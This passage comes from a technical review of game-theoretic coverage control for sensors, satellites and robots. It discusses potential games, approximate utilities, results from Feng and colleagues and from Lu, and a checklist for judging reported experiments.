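The benefit was much smaller in a simulation with six fixed sensors tracking two moving targets. The sensors gathered less than 0.5% more information with the game than with sequential greedy, whether the game used full information or either choice of neighbours. In one run, the sensors found a better solution than their final one but left it, because the approximate utilities were no longer aligned with the total information.

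An equilibrium layout is sure to remain one under approximate utilities if each sensor would lose at least 2δ by moving alone, where δ is the largest error in any utility. With marginal contributions in the running example, each sensor would lose 9 by leaving the better equilibrium, (Y, X), but only 1 by leaving the worse one, (X, Z). Errors of up to 4.5 therefore cannot destroy the better equilibrium, but errors slightly above 0.5 can destroy the worse one.

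### Satellites that share viewing time

*On Game Based Distributed Decision Approach for Multi-agent Optimal Coverage Problem* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage in time, for satellites that pass over a target and can adjust their positions along their orbit. W is the total time during which at least one satellite sees the target, minus a weighted energy penalty. Each satellite's utility is the time during which it alone sees the target, minus its own energy penalty with the same weight.

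Suppose one satellite sees the target from minute 0 to minute 10 and another sees it from minute 6 to minute 16. Together they cover 16 minutes, and each covers 6 minutes that the other does not. If the later satellite delays its pass by 4 minutes, with an energy penalty equivalent to 1 minute, it covers 10 minutes that the other does not, and its utility rises from 6 to 9. W also rises by 3, from 16 to 19. Feng and colleagues prove that the change in a satellite's utility always equals the change in W, so W is the potential even with the energy penalty included. Unlike the cameras of Zhu and Martinez, which receive equal shares, the satellites receive their marginal contributions.

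A satellite needs information only from satellites whose viewing periods overlap its own. These satellites are close to it in orbit, so communication should be easy. Since the satellites can shift their positions by any amount within a range, the learning rule stops when none of them can gain more than a small amount by moving alone. Only selected satellites, which Feng and colleagues call innovators, update in each round.

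In several simulated scenarios, this method took much less computing time than central optimisation and gave about the same result. This is useful evidence for large groups of satellites, but operators can often plan orbital adjustments on the ground well in advance, so the time saved matters most when plans have to change quickly.

### Robots that have to estimate what cells are worth

To compare its position with an unexplored one, a robot must estimate what it would find there. In *Experimental Validation of Game Theory-Based Coverage Control*, Lu (2016) tested an algorithm for this problem that Rahili and Ren had published in 2014. Three robots moved around a 5 m by 5 m floor divided into 100 cells, and each could set its sensing radius to zero, one or two cells. A robot's utility was its marginal contribution minus a sensing cost, which grew with the square of the radius, and a movement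 cost, which grew with the distance from its previous position.

Each robot fitted a statistical model to the values it had sensed and used the model to estimate values elsewhere. It then used binary log-linear learning to choose between its current action and a random nearby alternative. The most valuable cells lay along a diagonal, but Lu also placed some valuable cells in a corner and started one robot there to see whether it would get stuck.

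It did get stuck, and stayed in the corner for all 400 steps, partly because of the costs and the temperature. At Lu's settings, a robot at rest that expects no gain from moving one cell accepts the move only about 0.7% of the time. The model of the area was also a single bell-shaped hill, which cannot represent both a diagonal strip and a separate corner.

Lu then added a bonus for actions that would provide more information about unexplored cells. The bonus depends on where a robot measures, not on what it finds, so the robot can calculate it before moving. The bonus's weight started at 0.5 and fell to about 0.02 by step 400. With the bonus, the robot left the corner and moved to the diagonal. The group covered 84% of the area's total value before step 100, compared with about step 250 without the bonus.

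The bonus needed careful tuning. In simulations of the same area, the robot never left the corner when the weight of the bonus fell faster, and the robots kept moving when it fell too slowly. A designer who does not know the terrain cannot tune the weight this way. Lu reports one physical run with the bonus and one without it.

The robots measured their own movements and received commands over Wi-Fi, but a single laptop made all their decisions. Lu's program imitated a limited communication range by withholding the positions of robots that were too far apart, but it did not imitate lost or delayed messages. The energy costs came from a formula, and Lu suggests using battery readings in future work.

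Lu gives the potential as the sum of the robots' marginal contributions minus their costs. This is wrong when sensing areas overlap. In the running example, when sensor 1 moves from X to Y and sensor 2 stays at X, sensor 1's marginal contribution rises by 9, but the sum of both sensors' contributions rises by 19. The correct potential for a given set of previous positions is the covered value minus the costs, which is also what the designer wants to maximise.

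### Comparisons with Voronoi control and learned policies

Neither the two robot experiments nor the simulations of graph coverage and measurement selection compared the game with Voronoi control or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The PIPIP researchers state that conventional coverage control could never have found the valuable area behind the obstacles or followed it when it moved. The standard Voronoi method does need to know in advance how important each point is, but Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues cite work from 2009 that removes this requirement by adding adaptive control and learning. A fair test would run such a method on the same floor with the same starting positions.

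Feng and colleagues argue that the difficulty of obtaining training data limits the use of learned policies. This is a reasonable concern for satellites, but less so for robots in a building that a designer can simulate. A trained policy could also react immediately in a new area, whereas the robots in these experiments needed hundreds of steps. A comparison would have to test how well such a policy works in areas unlike those used for training.

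### A checklist for reported tests

- **Is the potential equal to W?** If the sensors receive equal shares, a rising potential may only mean that more of them are watching the same cells. The report should give the covered value separately, and any energy or processing cost in the utilities should also be in W.
- **Is the comparison with a true optimum or only with another method?** Small tests leave little excuse for omitting the optimum. Four identical robots on the 50 free squares of the PIPIP floor have only 230,300 possible layouts, which a laptop can check quickly. If the optimum is out of reach, the total value of all the cells is a safe upper limit. Lu's figure of 84% is a share of this total, so the robots achieved at least 84% of the best possible coverage.
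- **How many starting points did the researchers try?** A rule that reaches the best layout half the time has an even chance of looking perfect in a single run. Even ten successes in ten independent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.
- **Was communication realistic?** The report should state where the programs ran, how the sensors knew their own positions, and whether messages could arrive late or get lost. A central computer that hides some information from each robot tests only the effect of limited range.

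The table applies these questions to the tests.

| Test | Is the potential W? | Compared with | Runs or cases reported | Source of information about other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and obstacles (PIPIP) | Only if repeated readings count | Another learning rule | One run shown per setting | Overhead camera and computer |
| Agents on a graph | Yes | Complete coverage, and the same game with messages | One run per method | Detection of nearby agents |
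| Measurements, all choices known | Yes | True optimum and greedy methods | Three weather cases and one tracking scenario | Every sensor's choice, assumed known |
| Measurements, some choices known | No | True optimum in two of five cases, and greedy methods | Three weather cases, averaged over repeated runs, and two tracking cases | Choices of selected sensors, assumed known |
| Satellites | Yes | Central optimisation | Various scenarios | Satellites with overlapping viewing periods |
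| Robots estimating cell values | Yes, without the information bonus | Total value, and the same method without the bonus | One physical run per version | One laptop that hid distant robots |
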